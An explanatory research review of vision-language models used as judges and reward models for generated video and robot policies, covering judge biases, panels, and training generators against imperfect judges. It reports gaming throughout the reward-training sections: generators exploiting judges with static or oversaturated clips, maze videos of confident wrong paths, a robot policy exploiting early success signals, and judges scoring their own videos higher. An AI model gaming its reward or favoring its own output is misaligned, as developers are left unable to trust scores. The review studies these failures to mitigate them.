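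The right answer has to win outright, so a split vote counts as a mistake. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 52.8% with two votes to 62.9% with eight, but much of that rise may come from fewer split votes, since a judge that flipped a coin for every vote would go from 25% to 36%. The same rule puts pairwise judges at a disadvantage against judges that score answers separately, including Wei and colleagues' own model, which is the best on the benchmark at 63.8%.

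Islam and Song (2026), in *PLAYLISTEVAL*, had judges compare pairs of answers about collections of roughly 100 hours of video. The wrong answers contain visual errors that a transcript wouldn't reveal. Weaker judges, including Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, chose a different answer about half the time when the order was swapped. Exactly one of the two verdicts is right in each such case, so a judge that does this on half the pairs can't average more than 75% accuracy across the two orders, even if it gets all the other pairs right.

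The best judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, picked the better answer 75.4% of the time, while people agreed with the intended choice on 93.0% of a sample. This gap is weak evidence of how judges perform on short generated clips. Islam and Song examined 100 pairs that the strongest judges got wrong. In 61% of them, the search software never found the relevant part of the collection, which can't happen when the whole video lasts five seconds. In another 15%, the software found the right part but the sampled frames missed the decisive moment. The judge reasoned badly in 16% and misread a clear frame in 6%. These last three problems can also affect short clips.

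Judging generated video is also a different task from judging text answers about real video, because the judge has to find defects in the video itself, often with nothing pointing to them. A judge of text answers looks for a false statement and can use the statement to decide what to check. The wording of an answer can also give away which one is better, as it did in Zou and colleagues' tests.

Skill at one kind of judging often doesn't carry over to another. VideoJudge-7B, trained to judge answers about short videos, scored 47.8% on the 100-hour collections, where guessing gets 50%. On VURB, judges trained only on text or images did poorly, while training on 35,000 pairs of answers about video raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 52.4% to 62.5%. A high score on VURB is therefore weak evidence that a judge can score generated clips.

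Order effects probably carry over to video, because any judge that compares two clips gets them in some order, but their size may differ. Wu and colleagues randomized the order of the clips in WorldRewardBench. This prevents a position bias from consistently helping one generator, but it doesn't show how strong the bias is. Judging every pair in both orders and counting how often the judge prefers a different clip would show that, but it requires twice as many judgments.

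### Preference for a judge's own model

Three models judged the videos in *VibeVideoBench* and also made some of them, so Diao and colleagues could check whether the models favored their own videos. The researchers compared each judge's scores for visual and content quality with those of the other two, after adjusting for how strict each judge was overall. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored its own videos 0.16 points higher than the other judges did, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own 0.20 points higher. Gemini 4 Argon showed no clear preference for its own videos.

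These gaps don't prove self-preference, because the measure is relative and the three judges' figures for any one system add up to zero. Argon's figure for Sol's videos was −0.32, but Argon may have scored them too harshly and Sol may have scored them fairly.

Human votes help decide between these explanations. People preferred Sol's videos 16 percentage points less often than the judges did on average, so Sol probably overrated its own videos. They preferred Gemini 3.8 Flash's videos 11 points more often than the judges did, so its higher scores for its own videos may have been more accurate.

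When Diao and colleagues left out each judge's scores for its own videos, only the last two of the nine systems changed places in the ranking. In text-to-video generation, the judge and the generator are usually different models. The same company may make both, but this test can't show whether a Gemini judge favors clips from Veo, Google's video generator.

### Criteria fitted to each judge

Most benchmarks use the same questions for every judge, including questions about things that some judges can't detect. In June 2026, Cao and colleagues instead fitted separate criteria to each of 16 VLMs. They fitted the criteria on 200 generated clips that people had rated for physical plausibility and tested them on another 100.

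The VLM first lists the physical errors it finds in the 200 clips, and a language model groups them into a few criteria. The VLM then scores the clips on each criterion, and a regression shows which scores help predict the human ratings. The language model uses these results to drop, merge, split, rewrite or add criteria. Changes stay only if they improve a measure that rewards agreement with people and adds a bonus for information beyond a general impression of quality.

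On the 100 test clips, the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.239 with a fixed set of four criteria to 0.315 with the fitted ones, and every one of the 16 VLMs improved. The unedited first list of criteria reached 0.274. Gemini 3 Flash with thinking did best, rising from 0.346 to 0.484, while GLM-4.6V rose only from 0.116 to 0.138. With 100 clips, a gain that small could easily be due to chance.

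An average correlation of 0.315 is still low, because the scores of a judge at that level would explain only about a tenth of the variation in human ratings.

The fitted criteria also suggest what the judges overlook. Momentum, trajectories and rigidity appeared in the criteria for 15 of the 16 VLMs. The rule that solid objects can't pass through each other appeared for only five, and buoyancy for two. Fitting can raise agreement with people partly by leaving out questions that the judge answers badly, so the scores may ignore the errors those questions cover.

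### Panels of judges

Several judges can cancel out each other's random errors. In *VibeVideoBench*, three panels scored every video. Two panels used a single VLM each, and the third used one VLM for the picture and another for the sound. The table covers pairs in which people clearly preferred one video. Its last column counts half of the tied pairs as correct, as if a coin flip had settled each tie.

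| Panel | Ties | Right when not tied | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18% | 70.5% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46% | 73.3% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 14% | 69.6% | 67% |
| Average of all three | 6% | 73.3% | 72% |

Averaging added about five points over the best single panel, mostly by breaking ties.

The panels also seem to share some errors. Two judges that were each right 70% of the time and made independent mistakes would pick the same video in 58% of pairs. These panels picked the same video in 66% to 70% of pairs, perhaps because some pairs are hard for all of them. Adding equally lenient judges also wouldn't correct the high scores that the panels give to pairs people called bad.

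Panels also make thresholds harder to set. Claude Opus 5.5 met every core requirement on 84%, 93% or 52% of the tasks, depending on which panel judged the same videos. A developer who replaces one judge in a panel has to set the threshold again.

A panel can catch a defect only if at least one of its members can. The fitted criteria for five of Cao and colleagues' 16 VLMs mention the rule that solid objects can't pass through each other. If a judge detects violations of a rule only when its criteria mention that rule, a panel of three chosen at random from the 16 would have a 29% chance of missing such errors entirely. For errors in buoyancy, which only two VLMs' criteria mention, the chance would be 65%.

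Even if one member notices the defect, combining the panel's scores may hide it. If one of three judges takes off a point for a sixth finger, the deduction doesn't change a majority vote and lowers the average by only a third of a point. Using the lowest score would keep the full penalty but, like a worst-frame rule, would make false alarms more damaging.

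## What happens when a generator is trained against an imperfect judge

A judge that misses many defects makes a weak filter. About 84% of the frames in REACT-Frame, the single-frame test from *Thinking with Frames*, have a distortion. Suppose a developer gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 frames with the same mix and keeps only those it labels normal. At the error rates that Wang and colleagues measured, the judge removes 428 of the 840 distorted frames and 46 of the 160 normal ones. The developer loses almost half of the frames, and 78% of those left are still distorted. That share would be 76% with o3 and 83% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

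These figures are high partly because many of the original frames were distorted. Gemini passes 49% of distorted frames and 72% of normal ones, so it cuts the ratio of distorted to normal frames by almost a third, whatever the starting ratio. If only 20% of a better generator's frames were distorted, about 15% of the frames that passed would be. Running the same filter again would probably help little, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes on the same frame.

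### Why an unseen defect costs nothing

Unlike filtering, training changes what the generator makes. But it won't make hands with six fingers rarer if the judge never detects the extra finger and the error is unrelated to anything else the judge scores.

The defect becomes more common if it tends to occur with something the judge scores highly. Suppose half of a generator's clips of hands are sharp and half are soft, and the sixth finger appears in 30% of the sharp clips and 10% of the soft ones, or 20% overall. The judge gives sharp clips higher scores, so training raises their share to 90%. The sixth finger now appears in 28% of the clips, and the average score has risen.

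A judge that detects an extra finger can still favor the flawed hand if the penalty is too small. If the extra finger lowers the score by 0.2 points and sharpness raises it by 0.5, a sharp hand with six fingers scores higher than a blurry one with five.

### Four ways to use a score

Best-of-N sampling puts the least optimization pressure on the judge because it doesn't change the generator's weights and only selects among clips the generator can already make. Wang and colleagues sampled five clips per prompt from Wan2.1-1.3B and used a judge to pick one. This raised the VBench imaging quality score from 64.9 to 67.4 with UnifiedReward as the judge and to 67.5 with REACT.

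Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of clips. The judge's scores decide which clip in each pair is the winner, and training makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, compared with a frozen copy of the original generator. The loss resembles the Bradley-Terry loss for reward models:

loss = −log σ(β[g(winner) − g(loser)])

Here g is the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained generator is to make a clip than the frozen copy is, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. A video generator can't easily compute a clip's probability, so developers substitute a measure of how well the generator removes noise from the clip. Basic DPO uses only the order of the scores, so a lead of 0.01 points counts as much as a lead of 2. If developers make all the pairs before training starts, as they often do, the judge never scores the new kinds of clip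 that the generator learns to make.

Direct reward gradients need a judge whose internal calculations the developer can trace backwards. The software computes how the score would change with each pixel, follows that effect back through the last few denoising steps, and adjusts the generator's weights to raise the score. *Diffusion-DRF* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge. The method gets detailed information from a single clip, but it also rewards tiny pixel changes that raise the score without improving the picture.

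GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used to train VideoScore2, is also a common choice for video generators. The generator makes a group of clips for one prompt, often 6 to 16, and the judge scores them all. Each clip then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes clips with positive advantages more likely and clips with negative ones less likely, and it limits how much a single update can change the generator. The clips in a group have to differ, so the software adds random noise during generation. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a problem with this in image generators, where too much noise leaves grain in the picture and a reward model may reward the grain as if it were fine texture.

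DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, both from 2025, applied GRPO to visual generators. The 2025 survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* credits DanceGRPO with stabilizing long training runs and raising scores for visual appeal and text alignment.

### How GRPO magnifies small differences

Suppose a judge scores four clips 3.89, 3.90, 3.91 and 3.92. The mean is 3.905 and the standard deviation is about 0.011, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four clips with scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 get the same advantages, and GRPO therefore gives both groups the same weight in training. But gaps of 0.01 points are far smaller than the judge noise that Diao and colleagues measured, so the order of the first four clips may be little better than random.

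The problem gets worse as training goes on and the clips in a group become more alike. Suppose the true quality of the clips has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the judge's random noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The correlation between advantage and true quality is then 0.93. If the standard deviation of true quality shrinks to 0.05 points, the correlation falls to 0.24, but the advantages stay the same size.

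A consistent bias is worse than random noise, which partly cancels out over many updates. Suppose the judge also gives warm colors an extra 0.05 points. Early in training, being one standard deviation better than average in quality raises a clip's score ten times as much as having warm colors. Once the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.05 points, both raise the score equally. A bias too small to notice in a benchmark can therefore have a large influence late in training.

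Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, observed this narrowing in practice. The scores within a group moved closer together during training, both with VideoReward and with Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge, which led to frequent ties and updates driven by noise. (This paper and many others call VideoReward "VideoAlign".)

An exact tie is harmless by comparison, because every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the group. The usual fix for tied scores, averaging over token probabilities, breaks nearly all the ties. But if the clips really are equally good, GRPO scales up the tiny differences in their scores into a full-sized training signal.

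The Chinese company Meituan changed the formula for this reason when training its open generator, LongCat-Video. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes dividing by the largest standard deviation of any group in the batch instead of the group's own. If another prompt's clips have a standard deviation of 0.5, the four advantages in the example shrink to −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03. According to the report, this change made training more robust to the reward model's errors.

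### Gains from training on VLM scores

The LongCat-Video report describes its rewards in unusual detail. The developers used HPSv3, a VLM-based model that scores still images, for visual quality. They also used two versions of VideoReward, further trained on their own annotations, one for motion and one for text alignment. The reward scores rose during training, and the sample frames in the report look better afterwards.

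Companies that sell video generators also publish research on reward models. Members of Kuaishou's Kling team worked on REACT, and members of Tencent's Hunyuan team worked on SoliReward. Both papers test the reward on open-weight generators, so they don't show what the companies use in commercial products. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) introduces UnifiedReward-Flex and uses it for GRPO on two open generators, Wan2.1-14B and Wan2.2.

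The table shows what several groups gained on automatic benchmarks, with all scores out of 100.

| Generator | Reward | Method | Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1-1.3B | UnifiedReward | DPO | VBench imaging quality | 64.9 | 69.0 | Wang and colleagues, REACT |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | UnifiedReward and REACT, averaged | DPO | VBench imaging quality | 64.9 | 69.4 | Same |
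| Wan2.2-A14B | VideoReward | GRPO | VBench imaging quality | 64.0 | 64.8 | Tang and colleagues |
| Wan2.2-A14B | RewardVerse | GRPO | VBench imaging quality | 64.0 | 65.3 | Same |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | VideoReward | GRPO | VBench total | 79.6 | 79.5 | Li and colleagues |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GRPO | VBench total | 79.6 | 79.7 | Same |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | VideoReward | Direct gradients | VBench-2.0 total | 53.0 | 53.6 | Wang and colleagues, Diffusion-DRF |
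| Wan2.1-1.3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, detailed questions | Direct gradients | VBench-2.0 total | 53.0 | 55.4 | Same |

Most scores went up, so an imperfect judge can still be a useful reward. But most of the gains are small, and the scores also come from automatic metrics. The largest gains are in imaging quality, which is also the easiest thing for a judge to assess.

The totals also hide drops in individual scores. When Li and colleagues trained with VideoReward, the score for placing objects correctly relative to each other fell from 68.1 to 62.9, and aesthetic quality fell from 60.9 to 59.0. When Tang and colleagues used VideoReward to improve visual quality alone, the generator's score for following the text fell from 42.8 to 39.2. With their own RewardVerse as the reward, the text-following score rose to 44.6.

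In the *Diffusion-DRF* tests, Flow-GRPO lowered the generator's VBench-2.0 total from 53.0 to 50.6. The physics score rose from 48.4 to 54.4, but the creativity score fell from 53.8 to 44.7. These figures come from the best version of the generator saved during training, so stopping at a different point wouldn't have avoided the drop in the total.

### Stillness, garish colors and lost detail

Reward hacking in video often produces clips with little motion. In LongCat-Video, training with HPSv3 as the only reward made the clips more static. HPSv3 scores one frame at a time, and sharp frames are probably easier to produce when nothing moves. A still clip also avoids many errors that a better judge would penalize, since a cup that never moves can't jump or pass through a table. If the prompt asks for movement, the judge should give a still clip a lower score for text alignment, but a judge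 that reports the requested event whether or not it happens won't.

Other forms of hacking affect how the picture looks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey that covers image and video generators, lists oversaturated colors, artificial textures, fine grid patterns and blurry frames, along with motionless clips. The evidence on color comes mainly from images. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, rewards for beauty lead to oversaturated colors and extreme contrast. It also reports that rewarding a match to the prompt leads to deformed objects, such as lettering distorted in ways that make it easier for software to read.

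LongCat-Video's developers found that their motion judge favored certain colors, so they trained and ran it on grayscale video, which also reduced overfitting. In the *Diffusion-DRF* tests, specially trained reward models pushed the generator towards particular styles, such as flashy illustrations of people. The worst case was PickScore, a reward model for still images, which cut the generator's creativity score from 53.8 to 36.0.

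Li and colleagues warn that a generator rewarded for motion can raise its motion score by adding flicker or camera shake, which makes the video worse. This is more likely if the motion reward has a large weight early in training.

*Wan-R1* (2026) has the clearest example of a general-purpose VLM rewarding the wrong thing. The task was to generate a video of an agent solving a maze, and Qwen2.5-VL judged whether the agent had succeeded. The generator learned to show the agent moving smoothly and confidently along wrong paths, which the judge scored highly. A program that checked the path gave a more reliable reward, but it had to give partial credit for the generator to learn from it. When only a perfect path counted, nearly every clip scored zero, so GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from.

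A generator can lose movement for reasons other than reward hacking. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SHIFT* that generators that animate a starting image often lose movement after ordinary training on more videos, with no judge involved. To show that a judge caused the loss, a developer would need to compare the generator with one trained on similar data without the reward.

### Reward hacking step by step

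Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, measured how reward and quality diverged during training. Their reward model, which is not a VLM, shares part of the generator's network and reads the generator's latents, the compressed and partly noisy form of a video that the generator works on before decoding it into frames.

Wan2.1-1.3B was trained against this reward model, which stayed fixed. The VBench motion score is the percentage of test clips with clear movement.

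| Training step | Reward | Motion | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

Of the 72 clips scored for motion, the number with clear movement fell from 49 to 20. Subject consistency rose only because a subject that barely moves also barely changes. A developer who tracked only the reward and the consistency score would have seen steady progress.

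In a second run with a fixed reward model, movement had hardly changed after 500 steps, but imaging quality had dropped from 67.9 to 60.0. The same kind of reward can therefore cause stillness in one run and loss of detail in another, and a developer who checks for only one problem may miss the other.

Su and colleagues trace both failures to the generator moving away from the videos they had trained the reward model on. By step 1,000, the average score was 0.78 for generated videos and 0.54 for real ones. In another analysis, the generated videos formed a separate cluster outside the training data, with uniformly high scores.

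Ordinary accuracy gave little warning of this. The reward model picked the preferred video in 76.4% of pairs it hadn't seen in training, which is about as good as the better VLM judges manage on their own benchmarks. Su and colleagues also built versions that used different layers of the generator's network:

| Layer | Steps before motion fell below 30% | Correlation with the imaging quality of generated videos | Accuracy on pairs |
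|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 850 | 0.54 | 76.4% |
| 12 | 510 | 0.43 | 74.1% |
| 4 | 420 | 0.41 | 68.2% |
| 16 | 290 | 0.37 | 71.6% |

The reward model using layer 16 was more accurate than the one using layer 4, but the generator trained against it lost motion sooner. Ranking all four versions by how well their scores correlated with quality on generated videos gave the right order. Four versions are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests testing a reward model on the generator's own output as well as on existing pairs.

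A VLM judge would probably fail more slowly than the latent reward, which sends its gradients into the generator through a single denoising step, without a decoder in between. With GRPO and a VLM, the generator gets only a score for each finished clip, so it has to exploit a weakness in the judge by chance before training can reinforce it. The *Wan-R1* maze videos show that this does happen.

### Score spikes among good clips

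*SoliReward* (Lian and colleagues, December 2025) explains how the way a reward model is trained can make reward hacking more likely. Training on winner-loser pairs teaches the model to score good clips above bad ones, but it doesn't control how scores vary among the good clips. Some good clips may get extremely high scores because of a superficial feature, and a generator trained against the model will drift towards that feature.

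GRPO strengthens the effect. If eight clips have evenly spaced scores, the best one gets an advantage of 1.5. If seven are tied and the eighth is far ahead, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.6 and the others get −0.4 each. The update then depends mostly on a single clip, which may have scored highest because of the superficial feature.

To flatten these spikes, Lian and colleagues added pairs in which both clips had passed human inspection. For these pairs, the loss is lowest when the reward model gives each clip a 50% chance of being the better one:

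loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

Here *d* is the difference between the two scores. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.81 when they are one point apart and 1.13 when they are two points apart. Lian and colleagues call these "win-tie" pairs and used 150,000 of them alongside 350,000 ordinary pairs. They left out pairs in which both clips fail, because one may be much worse than the other.

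They then used GRPO to train HunyuanVideo, Tencent's open generator, with several rewards. The table shows VBench-2.0 scores for how well the videos depicted people.

| Reward | Anatomy | Clothes | Identity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 89.2 | 89.1 | 74.6 | 84.3 |
| VideoReward's motion score | 90.1 | 87.1 | 83.6 | 87.0 |
| SoliReward, ordinary pairs only | 91.5 | 90.6 | 78.6 | 86.9 |
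| SoliReward, with all kinds of ties | 92.5 | 89.2 | 79.2 | 87.0 |
| SoliReward, with win-tie pairs | 91.6 | 92.3 | 86.0 | 90.0 |

The win-tie pairs raised the reward model's accuracy only slightly, from 77.6% to 78.3%, but they improved the generator trained on it. Most of that improvement was in identity, or whether a person stays recognizably the same throughout the clip. Anatomy, which presumably covers errors such as a sixth finger, barely changed.

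The generator trained with win-tie pairs also got a higher VideoReward motion score than the generator trained on that score (0.33 against 0.16). So a generator can score higher with one judge by training on another. These results come from automatic measures, and they are consistent with the explanation about spikes but don't prove it.

Lian and colleagues acknowledge that treating passing clips as ties discards useful information if "pass" only means "good enough", because some of those clips are clearly better than others. Even if every clip in a group passes, GRPO still divides by the standard deviation, so it can magnify the small differences that remain.

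### Refitting the reward model during training

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the generator changes, so one remedy is to keep training it on the generator's latest output. In *CORE*, continued training by itself delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The motion score rose from 68 to between 84 and 90, depending on the learning rate, then fell to between 17 and 19. Subject consistency rose, as it had with the fixed reward model.

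The full method, CoRe, adds several restraints:

- The generator only has to match the score of a real video made for the same prompt, and it gets no further reward for exceeding it. It reached this target in 44% of its updates.
- A second term keeps the generated video's internal features close to those of the real video.
- The reward model also trains on real videos of low quality. Otherwise it might only learn to tell real videos from generated ones.

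Su and colleagues report that after 600 steps of training with CoRe, the generator has a motion score of 86.7 and averages 84.1 across six VBench measures, up from an average of 81.4 for the original generator. Imaging quality still fell, from 67.9 to 64.4. Two runs of the same method in the appendix average 81.0 and 81.4 at the same step, no better than the original. CoRe seems to prevent the collapse, but the improvement in quality is less certain.

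SHIFT also refits its reward model, which is not a VLM either. The reward model measures how pixels and tracked points move and learns to distinguish real movement from generated movement. The generator trains on real videos at the same time. Ye and colleagues report that this resolves the loss of movement after ordinary training. They also tried a simpler reward, based on a formula that measures how much a pixel's brightness changes as it moves. Directly minimizing that change produced blurry, static videos.

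Refitting a VLM judge is harder because collecting new human labels every few hundred steps would be slow and expensive. Using real videos as the good examples avoids the need for new labels, and might teach the judge to spot extra fingers, since real hands rarely have them. But the judge might just as easily learn some harmless difference between real and generated footage, and neither study tests this on a VLM.

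### Several rewards at once

Combining rewards helps when one reward penalizes a flaw that another encourages. In LongCat-Video, the motion reward counteracted the stillness that HPSv3 caused, while HPSv3 still improved the picture. Its training method computes advantages separately for each reward and adds them with weights, so a reward with a wide range of scores doesn't automatically dominate.

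Wang and colleagues got their best DPO results by averaging REACT and UnifiedReward, probably because REACT detects structural distortions that UnifiedReward often overlooks. The combination scored highest on all five reported VBench measures, except for ties in the best-of-five test, and the motion score rose from 52.7 to 55.4 instead of falling.

Combining rewards doesn't help with a defect that none of them detects. If one reward does detect the defect, combining it with others can weaken its effect. One of LongCat-Video's rewards uses only the best-scoring 30% of a clip's frames, so that changes in the scene don't lower the text-alignment score. A sixth finger in a tenth of the frames may have no effect on that reward. The developers also use an average over all the frames, but the finger has only a small effect on it.

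Fixed weights can also let a generator improve one quality at the expense of another. Li and colleagues developed TaRoS to prevent this. It adjusts the weights for every group of clips, favoring rewards on which the clips already score reasonably well but still differ clearly. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge, TaRoS raised the VBench total of Wan2.1-1.3B from 79.6 to 80.6, compared with 79.7 for fixed weights. On the larger Wan2.1-14B, the total rose from 81.5 to 82.1, but aesthetic quality fell from 65.3 to 60.7, so some trade-offs remained. TaRoS also still divides by each group's standard deviation, so if none of the rewards separates the clips, it magnifies noise as ordinary GRPO does.

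Some kinds of video need their own rewards. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) describes AnimeReward, whose developers found that general video rewards miss what matters in anime, particularly drawing style and character consistency.

### Limits on drift

Many methods penalize the generator for moving too far from its original behavior. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and a constant β sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best possible result of such training follows a simple formula:

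new probability of a clip ∝ original probability × e^(score/β)

Suppose one clip scores 0.2 points higher than another. Training multiplies its probability relative to the other clip by 1.2 when β = 1 and by 7.4 when β = 0.1. The formula is the same whether the higher score is deserved or comes from a flaw in the judge, so a stronger penalty slows real improvement along with hacking.

*Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* uses a KL weight of 0.004 to train Wan2.1-14B and a weight of zero to train an image generator. These values don't carry over directly to other systems because the scale of the rewards and the details of the algorithm also matter.

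*CORE* tests a different way to limit drift, which is to keep training the generator on real videos. Without this protection, the videos began to blur after about 15 updates, developed grid patterns by update 24 and collapsed by update 100. Training lasted far longer with it, but the run in which the motion score fell from 68 to 28 was a protected one. In another protected run, the reward showed no clear upward trend in 2,500 updates. Limits on drift seem to delay the damage, and developers still have to check the videos and decide when to stop.

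### Feedback about a particular part of the clip

Direct gradients can show the generator which part of a clip to fix, unlike a single score, but only if they are strongest where the mistake is. In *Diffusion-DRF* (January 2026), Wang and colleagues mapped the gradients for clips with an obvious error, such as a turtle whose shell was the wrong color. VideoReward's gradients were spread over the frame and often strongest in the wrong place. A general-purpose VLM did somewhat better when given a simple yes-or-no question, and when it was given more specific questions, its gradients were strongest on the shell. The paper shows only a few examples and doesn't measure how often each judge's gradients were strongest in the right place.

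The full Diffusion-DRF method uses the specific questions. A language model splits the prompt into details, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers questions about text alignment, physics and visual quality with "yes" or "no" and a short explanation. For physics and visual quality, Qwen also receives a real video that matches the prompt. The generator is then trained to make the reference answers more probable.

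Training with Diffusion-DRF raised the generator's VBench-2.0 total from 53.0 to 55.4, and the score stayed above its starting level throughout training. With VideoReward, the total rose at first and then gradually declined, and with PickScore it soon dropped well below the original. Human annotators compared 200 pairs of clips for text alignment. They preferred Diffusion-DRF in 29% of pairs and the original generator in 17%, and called the rest ties.

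The range of questions mattered. With questions about text alignment alone, the total fell to 52.2, below the original generator, and the score for realistic people dropped from 80.7 to 74.9. With all three kinds, that score was 80.5, so the method avoided a loss there but didn't bring a gain. (The published result for questions without explanations repeats another row of the table digit for digit, so it can't show how much the explanations add.)

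A general-purpose VLM can be a poor reward model even when its feedback is detailed. When Wang and colleagues lengthened the explanations to more than 100 words, the total score fell from 54.3 after 1,000 training steps to 51.9 after 3,000. They attribute the drop to the many irrelevant words, which dilute the useful part of the gradient.

### Could a generator learn which frames the judge gets?

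If a judge always gets the same frames, a generator could learn to make those frames good and neglect the ones in between. None of these studies tests whether this happens.

The judge's frame sampling would often be regular enough for the generator to learn. Li and colleagues train Wan2.1-1.3B on clips of 81 frames at 16 fps. A judge that samples at 2 fps gets every eighth frame, or 11 of the 81. Wan2.1 compresses about four video frames into one latent frame, so the sampled frames would fall in every second latent frame. The generator has information about each latent frame's position, so it could treat latent frames that contain a sampled frame differently from those that don't.

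Several things make the generator less likely to neglect the frames the judge doesn't sample. It has already learned to make smooth video, and neighboring frames are similar, so improving one tends to improve the next. Making the unsampled frames worse also doesn't raise the reward in itself. It helps only if it makes the sampled frames easier to improve, for instance by moving an awkward change of shape into a gap between them. Direct gradients seem more likely than GRPO to cause this, because they act on the sampled frames specifically, while GRPO raises or lowers the probability of the whole clip.

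The closest evidence comes from *Diffusion-DRF*, which varied how many frames of each 49-frame clip the judge received during training. The original generator's total was 53.0.

| Frames the judge gets | VBench-2.0 total | Creativity | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 53.0 | 53.8 | 48.4 |
| 2 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 54.1 |
| 4 | 51.5 | 43.2 | 54.5 |
| 6 | 52.2 | 43.9 | 53.8 |
| 8 | 54.8 | 54.5 | 56.0 |
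| 10 | 55.4 | 54.6 | 56.9 |

Training made the generator worse overall when the judge received only two to six frames. This fits the idea that quality drops in frames the judge doesn't receive, but a judge with so few frames also has less information about the clip and gives poorer feedback on all of it. If training had shifted errors into the gaps between sampled frames, the physics score would probably have fallen, but it rose even with two frames. Ten frames was the most that fit in memory, so the best number may be higher.

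With little compute, a developer could test whether a generator has adapted to the judge's frame sampling. The developer would score the generator's clips in two ways, both before and after training: once with the frames the judge gets during training, and once with frames halfway between them. If the two scores were about equal before training and the in-between frames scored lower afterwards, the generator would have adapted to the sampling pattern. Starting the sampling at a random frame for each clip would make the pattern much harder to exploit without increasing the number of frames the judge needs.

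## Judging videos of robots

VLMs also judge whether a robot has done its task. The robot is controlled by a policy, a program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The VLM gets frames of the robot's attempt and answers yes or no. Developers use the answers to compare policies or to reward one during training. The video can show a real robot, a simulated one or a generated prediction of what a robot would do. A question like whether a drawer is open usually has a correct answer, so the judge's errors are easier to measure here than when people compare how two clips look.

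### Grading a policy on generated video

Testing a policy on a real robot is slow. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) introduces WorldGym, which replaces the robot with a world model, in this case a video generator that predicts the next frames from recent frames and the robot's actions. The policy chooses actions from a starting image, the world model generates the frames that should follow, and the policy chooses its next actions from those. At the end, GPT-4o gets some of the frames and the task description and judges whether the robot succeeded.

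Quevedo and colleagues tested GPT-4o on videos with known outcomes. It accepted 95% of the successful attempts in the simulator LIBERO and 81% of those in RT-1, a collection of real robot recordings, and it rarely accepted a failure. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) cites a balanced accuracy of 0.89 for this judge on RT-1. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so the judge must have accepted only about 3% of the RT-1 failures. An earlier version, given only the first and last frames, was right on 59% to 83% of the LIBERO videos, depending on the group of tasks.

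Because the video has a low resolution, the judge's prompt tells GPT-4o to ignore, when necessary, which object the robot handles. A robot that puts the wrong object in the basket can therefore pass.

The table shows the success rates, in percent, of the open policy OpenVLA as estimated by WorldGym and as measured in the simulator. For the last three rows, the researchers added random noise to the policy's actions.

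| Policy and tasks | Simulator | WorldGym |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 91 | 69 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 72 | 56 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 56 | 28 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Long | 47 | 16 |
| Slight noise, all tasks | 9 | 50 |
| More noise, all tasks | 6 | 28 |
| Heavy noise, all tasks | 0 | 12 |

The order is right among the four task groups and among the three noisy policies, which Quevedo and colleagues emphasize. But OpenVLA without noise averages only 42% in WorldGym, less than the 50% for a noisy version that almost always fails. (The margins of error are wide, about 15 points for the noisy policy.)

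The judge's measured error rates can't explain this. A judge that accepts every success and 3% of failures would give the slightly noisy policy a success rate of about 12%. The researchers' explanation is that the world model generates successes that wouldn't happen in reality. The alternative is that GPT-4o is less accurate on generated frames than on real ones. If the researchers are right, even a perfect judge of the video would overestimate the policy's success rate.

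GPT-4o also does worse on a wider range of real attempts. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 0.69, and the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77. No judge got above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully or only almost fully inserted. When the evidence was ambiguous, the judges tended to answer that the robot had succeeded.

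Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini's balanced accuracy by 2.3 points, both overall and on assembly. This is close to the enlargement test that studies of generated video did not run. The small gain suggests that details lost in a wide shot cause some of the errors, but not most.

### A nut that never reached the peg

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a policy to make a simulated robot arm pick up a nut and place it on a peg. After every step, the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B received a few frames of the attempt and output 1 for success or 0 for failure, and these outputs were the only reward. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The VLM often output 1 too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the nut, and the policy learned to exploit these errors.

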